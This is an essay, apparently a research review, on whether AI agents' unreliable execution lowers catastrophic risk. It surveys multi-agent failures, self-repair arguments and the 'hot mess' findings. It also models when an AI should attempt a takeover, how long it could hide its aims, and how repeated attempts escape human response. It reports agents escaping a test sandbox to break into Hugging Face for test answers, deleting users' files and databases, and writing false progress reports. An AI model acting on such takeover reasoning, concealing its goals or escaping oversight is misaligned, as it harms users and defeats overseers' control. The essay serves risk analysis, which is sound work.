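On a small set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30% with four. Some of this drop may be because more agents presumably means more features that all have to work. If each agent had the same independent chance of success, 68.6% for two would imply about 57% for three and 47% for four. The actual results were well below that, so the agents seem to have interfered with each other's work.

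However, the test puts teams at a disadvantage. A single agent could do the whole job and see all of its work, so dividing the job brought little benefit and left each member of a pair seeing only half. Programmers who work together can usually see each other's code. The results therefore suggest that a copy has the same abilities as its original but doesn't know what the original has done since they separated. Better tools for sharing work might supply much of that knowledge.

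Earlier teams of agents also struggled. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied more than 1,600 records of agents working in seven popular software frameworks, with failure rates from 41% to 87%. They sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups: faults in how people had designed the system, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of the results. They doubt that better models alone would solve the problem. They write that "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" if their structure is flawed (quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent*, 2026).

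That comparison is fair, but people can also redesign a flawed structure, and most of the models in the study were at least a generation older than those in CooperBench. Researchers are still cataloguing such failures, though. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a classification meant to help catch them early. It examines only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how common the failures are.

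None of this work directly compares how well an agent works with a copy of itself and with a different model. CooperBench lets researchers pair identical or different models, so they could test whether GPT-5 works better with another GPT-5 than with Claude.

### The AI Village

The AI Village shows how mixed groups of agents fare over months. It is run by AI Digest, a project that tracks what AI systems can do. Each agent gets its own computer, internet access and a place in a group chat, and the group gets a new goal every few weeks. The Village started in April 2025 with four agents and had 27 by the time Kozobarich described it in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

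The agents have had some success getting people to cooperate. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that they raised about $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park, with help from human visitors in the chat. After the organisers closed the chat to people, the agents recruited 39 participants for an experiment but forgot to include a control group.

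Working as a group seems to have added little. The organisers gave some of the goals to one agent alone, and it typically did about as well as the whole Village. Sharing information sometimes helped, as when agents in a gaming contest copied each other's choice of game and scored higher. But sharing also spread mistakes. When OpenAI's o3 hallucinated a list of 93 contacts for the park event, the other agents agreed that it existed, and the group lost more than eight hours to it.

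More capable agents did not necessarily get more help. In 2026 the Village held another fundraiser with newer models and raised $510, less than the year before. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) attributes the drop mainly to a smaller human audience, because most of the earlier donations came from people who watched the agents. The newer agents made several websites and a promotional video, but aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents. The two fundraisers were not a controlled comparison, but they show how an agent can get better at its own work and still achieve less when the result depends on what people choose to do.

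The agents were also poor at using help. The organisers once offered them a way to call on people for physical tasks and encouraged them to think of uses for it. According to Kozobarich, one agent proposed a work of art visible from a satellite, and another scaled this back to a scavenger hunt. The group then kept adding to the hunt, and within five minutes the plan included time capsules buried around the world, environmental sensors and events across 24 time zones. Each addition made sense given the last, but the plan grew too large and failed. On another occasion, the agents spent a day looking for a document they had imagined. When people told them it didn't exist, they treated the correction as an attempt to deceive them.

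Some agents needed help to keep working. Claude Sonnet 4.5, struggling with technical faults, repeatedly promised to make progress but stopped 80 minutes early, and resumed only after repeated reminders. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro believed for two weeks that it was trapped, when it was clicking in the wrong places, and published a plea for help. Tekofsky says that newer models from late 2025 mostly stay on task and persist through setbacks. Kozobarich expects better models to be better workers, but not necessarily to work better together, because many of the failures arise only when agents interact.

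OpenAI's August 2026 report on the July incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is strong evidence that agents can sometimes coordinate on a large scale. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents organised themselves into a joint attack, although they were supposed to work in isolation.

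## Whether greater capability removes these failings

The last of the four premises is the easiest to attack. It holds that neither developers nor agents will remove the causes of these failings in time. Agents already complete much longer tasks than they did in 2023, and an agent clever enough to run a company might also be able to work out why it keeps dropping its plans and stop doing so.

### An agent that repairs itself

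Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that any sufficiently advanced AI system with a goal will tend to improve itself unless something counteracts that tendency. In one of his examples, a chess-playing robot that makes its learning more efficient will play better for the rest of its existence, so the improvement can be worthwhile even if it takes a lot of resources. The same reasoning applies to failures of execution. A robot that keeps interrupting its study of openings will win fewer games, so by its own standards it has a reason to break the habit.

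Omohundro expects machines to go further in this than people or animals have. Competition removes only the faults that rivals currently exploit, but an AI that can examine its own program could look for every fault, including those nobody has exploited yet. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk about the paper, he adds that the repair must not take too many resources. The agent needn't start out rational. In an earlier talk on his website, Self-Aware Systems (2007), he said that self-improvement pushes systems of every design towards behaving like the rational agent of economics.

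To fix a fault in itself, an agent has to notice the fault, be able to change itself, trust the change and not put off the repair.

An agent can most easily notice a failing when it falls short of a standard it holds at the time. If it writes "open the remaining 69 files" and then doesn't, its log contains evidence of the fault. This is harder for a naive hyperbolic discounter, which would have to compare today's choice with last week's plan because each postponement looks right when it happens. Language models also don't reliably learn from evidence of their failings. When Barkan and colleagues showed models their own failures, only some became less confident.

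Current agents can change how they work by rewriting their notes, setting reminders or writing programs that check their work, but they usually can't alter the billions of numbers in their underlying models, and wouldn't know which to alter if they could. Omohundro doubts that such barriers would stop a very capable system, which would treat them as problems to solve. For example, if its designers gave it a revulsion against changing its own code, it might build a second program to do the forbidden calculations.

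But getting round a developer's security is a long project, and an agent that abandons long projects may abandon this one. Omohundro assumes the agent can already finish such projects, which the argument says it will be bad at. The agent could perhaps start with a small repair, such as adding a reminder. That might make it a little more persistent, and it could then manage a larger repair.

A capable AI may also have trouble trusting the systems it builds. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI has the same reasons as people to fear a more capable successor. Suppose an AI that makes paper clips builds a cleverer system to collect steel. The new system may take apart the hardware that the first one runs on and resist being switched off. Giving the new system the same goal may not help, because if that goal counts only the paper clips a system makes itself, the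 new system is a stronger rival.

Salib thinks an AI of roughly human ability would understand this danger but would not yet know how to avoid it, so it would prefer to wait. He also thinks AIs would find it easier than people do to agree not to race each other. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at about human ability, at least if AIs get to decide.

His argument is stronger against building a smarter successor than against fixing a fault. A reminder to finish a task doesn't create a rival, but retraining the whole model might, because it could change the agent's goals as well as its habits. An agent that couldn't check the result would be right to hesitate. However, developers don't need an agent's consent to train its successor.

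The argument also has a gap at a step before any of these conditions matter. *AI prediction case study 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Omohundro relies on a theorem about which agents can lose out to others. The theorem doesn't directly imply that an agent that can lose out will be driven to reform itself. The post also mentions that some people don't want to improve themselves.

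### Six reasons to leave a fault alone

A hyperbolic discounter could tie its preferences to calendar dates so that it no longer changes its mind as a date approaches. Miller and Yampolskiy describe this repair and give six reasons why an AI might not make it, at least at first.

1. Its creators may have blocked changes to its goals, perhaps because they believed they had got the goals right. This is a good reason to expect the fault to last for a while. But creators who can block the repair may also be able to make it, and will want to if the agent's delays cost them money.
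2. The AI might not want to change. It could dislike altering its goals as such, or it could have goals that pull against each other. Miller and Yampolskiy imagine someone who most wants to marry a very charitable person but minds coming second to strangers. To stop minding, they might have to change too much of themselves. This explains why an agent would keep conflicting goals better than it explains why it would keep a preference that reverses overnight.
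3. It might control its later self in some other way. It could make that self less intelligent, or hide information from it, so that the later self defers to the earlier one's judgement. If this works, the plan gets done, so it is really another cure. It is a risky one, because a weakened agent will cope badly with anything the plan didn't foresee.
4. It might wait until people no longer control it, to avoid revealing that it can change its goals. That takes patience over a long period, which is hard for an agent that discounts steeply, and the reason disappears once the agent is free.
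5. The repair might take time that the AI needs for something more urgent. The example in the paper is an AI racing to claim the resources of an expanding universe, which would lose some of them for ever by pausing for a few nanoseconds.
6. Relativity might get in the way. Clocks run at different rates for objects that move very fast or are near a black hole, so a travelling AI might have no absolute measure of elapsed time to tie its preferences to.

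The reason based on relativity is the weakest. An agent running a shop could ignore relativity, and one travelling between stars could choose a single clock and calculate its reading.

The reason about urgency seems to me the strongest, although the example is far-fetched. A repair takes effort now and brings its benefits later, like a chore that never gets done. Miller and Yampolskiy describe a single wait, but a naive agent could decide every week that next week would be a better time. The less effort the repair takes, the less the agent gains by waiting, so I would expect it to make a repair that took no effort at once.

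### Putting off self-knowledge

In *Procrastination and Learning about Self-Control* (2019), the economists Else Gry Bro Christensen and Takeshi Murooka found a case in which people put off even a free step towards repair. They model a person who doesn't know whether her future self will have time-consistent preferences. Finding out is free but takes a day, and in the simplest version of the model she has to do it before she can start a certain task.

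In their example, the task takes effort valued at 1 and brings a benefit valued at slightly more than 1.5 the day after. The person gives anything t days away a weight of 1/(1 + t/2). Today, she values doing the task tomorrow at about 0.083 and doing it in two days at about 0.1, the highest value for any date. She would therefore rather do it in two days, which means finding out about herself tomorrow instead of today.

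Let q be the probability she gives to being consistent from tomorrow on. If she is, she'll find out tomorrow and do the task the day after, so waiting is worth at least 0.1q. Finding out today is worth at most 0.083q + 0.1(1 − q). So waiting is better whenever q is above 6/7 (about 86%). The next day she faces the same choice with the same belief, and waits again. If she is confident enough and there is no deadline, she never finds out and never does the task. With a deadline, she finds out just in time to meet it.

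In another of their examples, a school-leaver is choosing between starting an apprenticeship this year and going to university next year. If she knew that she lacked self-control, she would start the apprenticeship. But she believes she'll have more self-control next year, so she plans to go to university then, and ends up doing neither. An AI agent could make a similar mistake by planning a thorough rewrite of itself for next month instead of setting a reminder today.

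However, the model's assumptions suit people better than machines. In the model, learning about herself takes the person a day, but an agent could read its own log in seconds, or have a copy read it while the agent got on with the task. Its developer could also tell it that it procrastinates, whereas few people have anyone who knows them that well. The model assumes that the person can't commit herself in advance, and that she doesn't draw the obvious conclusion about herself from being impatient today. If learning were free and she could commit herself, she wouldn't put off learning. The result for free learning requires hyperbolic discounting or something like it, and disappears if she gives extra weight only to the present and weighs all later dates consistently.

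### Money pumps

Another argument for expecting capable agents to have orderly preferences is that disorderly ones cost money. Omohundro imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. They would pay for one flight after another and end up where they started. Philosophers call this a *money pump*, a series of trades that an agent accepts at every step even though together they guarantee a loss.

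The hyperbolic agent that changed its mind overnight is open to the same trick. Suppose it holds a ticket that pays 16 on Tuesday. On Monday it will pay 1 to exchange this for a ticket that pays 30 on Wednesday, because it values the 30 at 10 and the 16 at only 8. On Tuesday it values the 16 at 16 and the 30 at 15, so it will pay another 0.5 to change back. It now has its original ticket and is 1.5 poorer. An agent that understood its own preferences would foresee the second exchange and refuse the first.

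The general version of the argument uses the idea of *expected utility*. To find the expected utility of a choice, an agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. With money in place of value, a bet on a fair coin that wins £10 or loses £4 has an expected value of £3. A theorem shows that an agent will act as if it were maximising expected utility if its preferences meet four conditions:

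- it can compare any two options;
- its preferences never run in a circle;
- if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, but not when the chance of C is;
- if it prefers A to B, mixing both with the same chance of some third outcome doesn't reverse the preference.

According to the argument, anyone who breaks one of these conditions is vulnerable to a money pump, and very capable agents won't be vulnerable. They will therefore act as if they were maximising expected utility, which lets us predict what they'll do.

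Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, rejects every step of this argument. Nobody has found a money pump for the third condition. An agent that breaks it might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, and the same to avoid a 0.01% risk or any smaller one. That is strange, but each penny lowers the agent's risk, so the agent isn't guaranteed to lose overall.

Bales also doubts that capable agents will work hard to avoid money pumps. A weakness does no harm until somebody knows about it, wants to exploit it and is able to. People who exploit others mostly use force, lies or better information, and consistent preferences don't protect against these. Companies compete fiercely, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. On a board of three, Alice and Bob may prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol Y to Z, and Carol and Alice Z to X. Presumably this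 rarely costs the company enough to be worth changing.

The repair has drawbacks as well. Calculating expected utility exactly can take an impractical amount of computation, and the effort might do more good elsewhere, for example in learning about the stock market. An agent with circular preferences also has to give one of them up. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and builds a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will pay to swap C for A, which the original agent considers a change for the worse.

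Bales's last objection matters most for the failings of clever people. Any behaviour can count as maximising expected utility if one chooses the values to fit. Someone who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back may value each thing most at the time they get it. In the same way, Cegłowski's roommate can count as maximising expected utility by lying on the sofa. An agent could therefore meet all four conditions and still spend its life doing nothing.

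He allows a weaker conclusion, that pressure to be competent will push AI systems towards preferences that others can't exploit, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a real danger. That seems right, and it gives some reason to expect that very capable agents won't be naive hyperbolic discounters, since anyone who traded with one regularly could learn to profit from it. It gives much less reason to expect that they won't forget a policy or make a mistake at the fortieth step, because an agent with consistent preferences can still do both.

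### Training for reliability

Bales finds it unclear whether AI systems will modify themselves to avoid exploitation, and puts more weight on what their developers will do. Developers work to make systems more competent, less competent systems lose money and attention, and developers increasingly use AI to improve the next generation. Improvement by developers avoids most of the ways self-repair could fail, because the agent doesn't have to notice its fault, want to change or get round to it. Developers retrain a model even if it would have put off learning about its own self-control.

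Training should be good at removing failings that lower scores on tasks short enough to repeat thousands of times. An agent that put off the hard part of a two-hour coding job would finish fewer jobs, so reinforcement learning would favour whatever made it start sooner. Results so far fit this. Training models to reason before answering stopped earlier mistakes from causing later ones in the running-total experiment, and reinforcement learning weakened a small model's habit of choosing familiar buttons. The habit of hurrying when the context window seemed nearly full had largely disappeared in the next model, though Anthropic hasn't said whether training was the reason.

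Failings that appear only over months are harder to train away. A developer has to wait half a year for a single result from a shop that runs that long. Luna's neglect of its attendance policy might never show up in tasks that last an afternoon. Simulated businesses help because they can get through a year of trading much faster than a real shop, but simulated employees may not be late in the ways that real ones are. Bales mentions a similar limit, that training may make a system's preferences orderly only in situations like those it trained on.

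Training cannot remove an agent's limits on memory and computation or provide supplies that have run out, but the agent can learn to work within those limits and to order supplies earlier.

Training can also create failings, as it may have done with false reports, skipped work and Claudius's discounts. If graders never reward an agent for giving up, it may learn to keep going when it is making no progress. In each case the developer wants reliability but rewards something slightly different. Paying developers for reliability only partly solves this, because customers can't always tell a reliable agent from one that writes convincing reports.

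Training tasks usually begin with an instruction, so a model may learn to finish what it is asked to do without learning to start work on its own. This side effect would directly affect agents that have their own goals, and it would fit Petersson's observation that agents often fail to act without a direct prompt. Developers could correct it by rewarding useful work that nobody requested, but some customers would rather have an agent that waits for instructions.

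Otherwise, training on other people's tasks probably carries over to an agent's own. Keeping a list, checking each step and returning to a job after an interruption take the same skills whoever chose the goal. An agent that can run a customer's warehouse for a year should be able to keep up a project of its own, unless it cares much less about the project.

### The hot-mess hypothesis

In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher, suggested that greater intelligence might make these failings worse. On his "hot mess" theory, the more intelligent something is, the less its behaviour looks like the pursuit of a single goal. As some support for a related idea, Bales mentions that many animals seem to come closer than people to meeting the conditions of expected utility theory, perhaps because people draw finer distinctions and so have more preferences that can conflict.

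Sohl-Dickstein tested the theory with a survey. Some people ranked AI models, living things, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence. In every category, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey measured people's impressions, and familiarity could explain some of the result. People hear a lot about a famous person's mixed motives and very little about a beetle's. A creature that can do only one thing will also look coherent, even if it does it badly.

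In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), including Sohl-Dickstein, used measurements instead of impressions. They gave AI models the same task many times and split the error into two parts. *Bias* is how far the average attempt is from the right answer, and *variance* is how much the attempts differ from one another. When error is the average squared distance from the right answer, it equals bias² plus variance. They measure *incoherence* as variance divided by total error.

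Suppose an agent should order 100 cans of drink a week, and that each agent in the table makes its two orders equally often.

| Agent | Orders | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 and 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| B | 90 and 110 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| C | 98 and 114 | 36 | 64 | 100 | 64% |
| C after an upgrade | 99 and 105 | 4 | 9 | 13 | 69% |

Agent A behaves as if it had the wrong target, while agent B has the right target on average but never hits it. The measure needs care because incoherence can rise even when an agent improves. In the last row, the upgrade makes agent C much better and cuts its variance by 86%, but its incoherence rises because its bias falls even faster.

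### What the measurements found

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 attempts at each question or repair. For multiple-choice questions they used a probability-based version of the formula, and two other versions gave similar results.

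The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. This is partly because harder questions take longer. To account for this, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts were considerably more incoherent, although about as many were right.

Thinking for longer may not be what causes incoherence, since a model that is unsure may both think for longer and give different answers on different attempts. When the researchers instead raised the amount of reasoning models could do, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Extra reasoning therefore seems to help a little, and an unusually long attempt may be more a sign of difficulty than a cause of it.

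Size had mixed effects on incoherence. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest ones, incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. Total error fell with size at every level of difficulty, and fell fastest on the hardest questions. Where incoherence rose, the larger models had less error overall but a larger share of it was due to variance, as with agent C after its upgrade.

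An experiment by Hägele and colleagues comes closest to separating knowing a goal from reaching it. They trained small, purpose-built models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function, then let each model find its own way down. Larger models ended nearer the lowest point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. This means that as the models grew, their ability to identify the goal improved faster than their ability to pursue it consistently.

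This is the best evidence in the paper that execution lags behind understanding. But the training method may explain much of the gap. During training, the models predicted each step from a position on the original program's path, so they had no practice at recovering from their own mistakes. Reinforcement learning would let a model leave that path and reward it for still reaching the bottom. Developers train most of today's agents partly in that way, so the gap might be smaller for them.

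Hägele and colleagues did not investigate why incoherence grows, but they suggest two explanations. One is that very few of the ways a complex system could behave amount to steadily pursuing a fixed goal, so we shouldn't expect AI systems to do this without considerable effort. This resembles Miller and Yampolskiy's argument that most ways of discounting are inconsistent, and it has the same weakness, which is that training doesn't produce behaviour at random. Developers are also making a considerable effort.

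The other suggestion, that small variations accumulate over a long series of actions unless something corrects them, seems more persuasive. One correction is to average several attempts. Averaging four of agent C's orders would cut its variance from 64 to 16 and leave its bias² at 36. With o4-mini on science questions, variance fell in this way as the researchers averaged up to 32 answers. The method is of little use for actions in the world, since an agent can't sign a lease many times and average the results, though it can write many drafts of the lease before signing.

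These results are in some tension with METR's data, in which an agent's attempts at the same task usually all succeeded or all failed. An agent that fails every time has no variance if one counts only success and failure. The two findings are compatible, because an agent can fail the same task in a different way each time, and the software tests that Hägele and colleagues used gave credit for partial success. But the amount of incoherence evidently depends on what one counts as the outcome.

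An agent can also vary between attempts while keeping the same goal. A burglar who tries a different window every night and never gets in would score as highly incoherent, although he wants the same thing each time. To find out whether an agent abandons its goal, researchers would have to look within a single attempt for the point where its actions stop serving that goal. Researchers did something like this in the experiments on goal drift, and the best agent hardly drifted.

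## What unreliable execution means for catastrophic risk

If capable AI agents often fail at their plans, any one attempt at a takeover is less likely to work. But an agent that keeps trying may eventually succeed, and its failed attempts may do a lot of damage. How far unreliability lowers the risk of a catastrophe depends on how people respond to the failures and on how much harm an agent can do without completing a plan.

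### Where the argument needs execution

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) sets out what he sees as the core argument for expecting power-seeking AI agents to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The argument has six premises about the years up to 2070. Carlsmith gives each a rough probability, assuming the ones before it are true. The last column of the table adds how unreliable execution would affect each premise.

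| Premise | Probability | Effect of unreliable execution |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make and execute plans, and that understand what power would gain them | 65% | Delays it |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | Weakens it for a time |
| Building systems that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | Little |
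| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Weakens it |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Weakens it |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | None |

The probabilities multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith calls the figures unstable, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith's first premise covers carrying out plans as well as making them, but he sets a modest standard for this. One of his examples is planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it. The system doesn't have to plan in all circumstances, keep the same objectives or maximise anything. People meet this standard even though they miss deadlines and break resolutions, so an AI agent could drop many of its plans and still meet it.

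Unreliable execution matters more for the premises about whether power-seeking succeeds. If it lowered the probability of trillion-dollar damage from 65% to 50%, and the probability that this damage grows into a permanent loss of power from 40% to 20%, the total probability would fall from about 5% to about 2%.

But it's easy to count the same weakness twice. Agents that had done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, about as much as six Hurricane Katrinas, would have shown that they can carry out some of their plans. That total covers all such agents, so no single agent has to complete a very long plan. Carlsmith also doesn't expect people to deliberately deploy obviously useless agents, so the agents that companies trust with money and networks will tend to be those that finished their work in tests.

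### Whether an unreliable agent would try

Carlsmith (2024) writes in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* that an agent needs "adequate execution coherence" to take over the world, meaning that it must behave consistently enough to carry out its chosen plan. He notes that people often lack this, as when someone resolves to go to the gym every day and doesn't. But he expects AI agents to have it, because developers are trying to build assistants that can run a company or finish a week-long coding project. Less ambitious power-seeking, such as interfering with an attempt to switch the agent off, may need much less persistence than a takeover.

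An agent that expects a takeover attempt to fail has less reason to try. Carlsmith compares an attempt with the agent's best peaceful alternative. Suppose an agent values that alternative at 60, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. It gains from trying only if its chance of success is above 60%. With a 5% chance of success, it would try only if the peaceful alternative was worth less than 5. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI risk rarely discuss this trade-off because they assume an agent so powerful that it's almost certain to succeed.

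Unreliability deters only an agent that knows how unreliable it is. Carlsmith assumes that the agent judges its chances of success fairly well, but the language models that Barkan and colleagues tested overestimated their chances. An agent that thinks it has a 70% chance will try even if its real chance is 5%.

Matthew Barnett, in a comment on Carlsmith's post, argues that an AI may well do better by peaceful means than by war. It could sell its services, grow rich lawfully and buy a vast number of paper clips, while a war would be expensive and the AI could lose everything. Erich Grunewald replies that a takeover doesn't have to be a single violent event. He argues that early humans had similar reasons not to fight Neanderthals, and no one human was in charge, yet the Neanderthals died out largely because of what humans did. Barnett answers that this shows only that such things sometimes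 happen, not that they happen by default. Still, if Grunewald is right about the Neanderthals, one population can displace another without anyone carrying out a plan to do so.

### Agents that only lean towards a goal

The usual argument for catastrophic risk from AI is that superhuman AI systems will have goals, that most of the goals they might have would be disastrous for people, and that such systems could take control of the future. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) questions whether AI systems will pursue their goals zealously enough for this argument to work.

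The claim that most goals would be disastrous makes most sense for a maximiser, which always takes its highest-scoring option. Nearly any resource could help such a system, so it comes into conflict with others even when its goals are harmless. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but if either project could fail for lack of energy, the two people would compete for it.

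No physical system can be a perfect maximiser, because the calculations are too hard. Grace calls systems that push towards a goal without maximising *pseudo-agents*. They range from a thermostat to something that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. She thinks many useful systems could be "weak pseudo-agents", which make an outcome much more likely but don't search for new ways to bring it about. For example, a robot with a huge set of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway, might tidy a house reliably without looking for a better way to do it.

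Customers may prefer AI systems that don't maximise a goal. Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. If maximisers do damage whenever their goals are slightly wrong, buyers of AI have a similar reason to avoid them. In the future she describes, an AI that works to make Walmart profitable forecasts the market and makes strategic plans, but it doesn't invent nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because its designers didn't build it to behave that way.

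She also doubts that a system that tries to become more consistent will always succeed. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that its view of oranges and pears is inconsistent and decides to value them equally. It still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular. Grace suspects such failed repairs are rarer than successful ones.

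A weak pseudo-agent may be doing everything it set out to do, as Cegłowski's roommate was if all he wanted was to play World of Warcraft. Grace's argument is a reason to think that a system won't plan a takeover, while unreliable execution is a reason to think that a system that did plan one might fail. Both would lower the risk, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (2022), Jenner and Treutlein argue that existing work already answers Grace's points or that they no longer apply if the argument for AI risk is changed slightly. Carlsmith's 2021 version of the argument supports their view, because he deliberately avoids assuming that AI agents are maximisers. An agent that needs money for a project has a reason to seek control of the budget, whether or not it maximises anything.

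Human history also seems to me a good answer to anyone who thinks that only a perfect maximiser could be dangerous. By Grace's own account people are pseudo-agents, yet they have conquered one another's countries and wiped out many other species. She concedes that people are already enough like maximisers to be alarming. This doesn't show that AI agents will be as persistent as people, and Grace is right that we don't know how strongly training and competition push AI systems towards pursuing goals consistently, or how much consistency a catastrophe requires.

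### Acting before it is ready

An agent whose plan would probably fail today could wait and improve, but waiting is risky if it has rivals. If one AI agent wants to turn the world into paper clips and another wants to turn it into pencils, they can't both succeed, so each new agent with incompatible goals threatens all the earlier ones. The threat may even come from an agent's own developer, because companies replace their software often and the next version may have slightly different goals. An agent that expects to be replaced next month would have to act before then.

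A simple model shows how this affects the agent's timing. To get everything it wants, the agent has to overcome people and then beat its rivals. Suppose all N contenders are equally strong, so each has a 1/N chance of beating the rest. The agent begins as the only contender, with a 1% chance of overcoming people. If it improves fast, each year that chance doubles, until it reaches 100%, and the number of contenders grows by half. If it improves slowly, each year the chance grows by half and the number of contenders doubles.

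| Years the agent waits | Fast improver's chance of winning | Slow improver's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| 7 | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 0.06% |

The agent that improves quickly does best by waiting about seven years before attacking, while the one that improves slowly does best by attacking immediately, even with a 99% chance of failing. If most agents improved slowly, people would see a series of attacks that each had very little chance of success.

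In the model, however, anything short of total victory is worth nothing to an agent. An agent that had a tolerable peaceful alternative would have no reason to gamble on a 1% chance of victory. The paper-clip agent and the pencil agent could also agree to make both products in proportion to the agents' strength, if each trusted the other to keep the agreement. Such trust may be difficult between agents that break their commitments, as the paired coding agents in CooperBench often did.

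Waiting is also a long plan. The agent has to keep its aim, hide it, and do its ordinary work convincingly, perhaps for years. If it has a 2% chance of giving itself away each month, its chance of staying hidden for seven years is about 18%. So poor execution makes early exposure more likely even for an agent with no rivals.

Early failures make a catastrophe less likely if people respond to them well. Carlsmith calls these failures *warning shots* and thinks frightening incidents could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents contributed to a decline in nuclear power use in countries such as the United States.

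But he warns against relying on this. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus about it in the 1980s, yet the problem is still growing. Attempts to fix a fault can also hide it. An agent penalised for lying may learn to avoid only the lies its developers would detect. More capable agents will be better at predicting what people will notice, so incidents may become rarer without the agents becoming safer.

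People may also learn the wrong lesson from an attack that fails because the agent lost track of its plan. Carlsmith mentions the risk that people will blame early incidents on a lack of intelligence instead of on the agents' aims. Developers already have a commercial reason to make agents more reliable. If they responded to the attack by improving the agent's memory without changing its aims, they would remove the fault that made the attack fail.

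### Fifty attempts

A dangerous plan that usually fails can still be likely to succeed at least once if agents try it many times. Suppose a plan fails 95% of the time and agents try it 50 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that they all fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the chance of at least one success is about 92%. Software that can run in thousands of copies could easily make 50 attempts. The result depends heavily on the failure rate, though. If the plan fails 99.9% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is only about 5%.

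It is a strong assumption that attempts succeed or fail independently. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that copies of a model running in parallel don't necessarily produce independent results. On METR's tasks, too, an agent's attempts at a given task usually all succeeded or all failed.

Perhaps the plan's 5% chance of success is really a 5% chance that the world's defences have a gap, which any attempt would get through. In that case, 50 attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. If there is instead a 10% chance of a gap, and each attempt has an even chance of getting through it, the first attempt still has a 5% chance of success, but the chance that at least one of the 50 succeeds is only about 10%. Attempts by different models, or by an agent that changes its method each time, would be less alike, so the true figure could be anywhere between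 5% and 92%.

A failed attempt may also alert people, who may then prevent further attempts. The table uses the earlier example of 50 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, made one after another.

| Chance that a failure leads people to prevent all further attempts | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 92% |
| 2% | 70% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 50% | 10% |

Even a partial response helps a great deal. If each failure only halved the next attempt's chance of success, the total would again be about 10%.

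These figures depend on people having time to respond between attempts, and people would have none if fifty attempts happened at once. The figures also depend on agents not improving between attempts, but the time horizons of AI agents have grown quickly, and next year's model might succeed with a plan that this year's can't carry out. Repetition is therefore most dangerous when agents improve faster than people respond.

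### Harm without a long plan

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish how much freedom people give a system from how reliably the system uses it. A system may have broad permissions and be bad at long tasks, but much harm doesn't require a long plan. One brief action can have lasting consequences, and an error can do great damage even if the system never planned to overcome human opposition.

Users reported small cases of this in July 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.6. According to Nolan, the investor Matt Shumer said that an agent running the model's Sol variant deleted almost all the files on his Mac. He had given it fewer safety restrictions than normal, and it worked alone for more than an hour before he stopped it. Bruno Lemos, a developer at Unlayer, said that the same model wiped his live production database. The model later wrote that its tests had deleted the data by mistake. OpenAI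 acknowledged the problems and said it was working to fix them.

These are the users' own accounts, and they don't show how often such errors happen. But deleting the data took only permission and a mistake, so being bad at long projects did not make the agents safe. Unreliability makes this kind of harm more likely, since more careful agents would probably have left the data alone.

The break-in at Hugging Face that month falls between a single error and a long plan. According to OpenAI's account, which Nolan summarises, its models escaped from a test environment, exploited a previously unknown software flaw and used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's live systems. They had inferred that the answers to their test might be there. The break-in took several successful steps, but far less patience than a hidden plan for world domination, which might need years.

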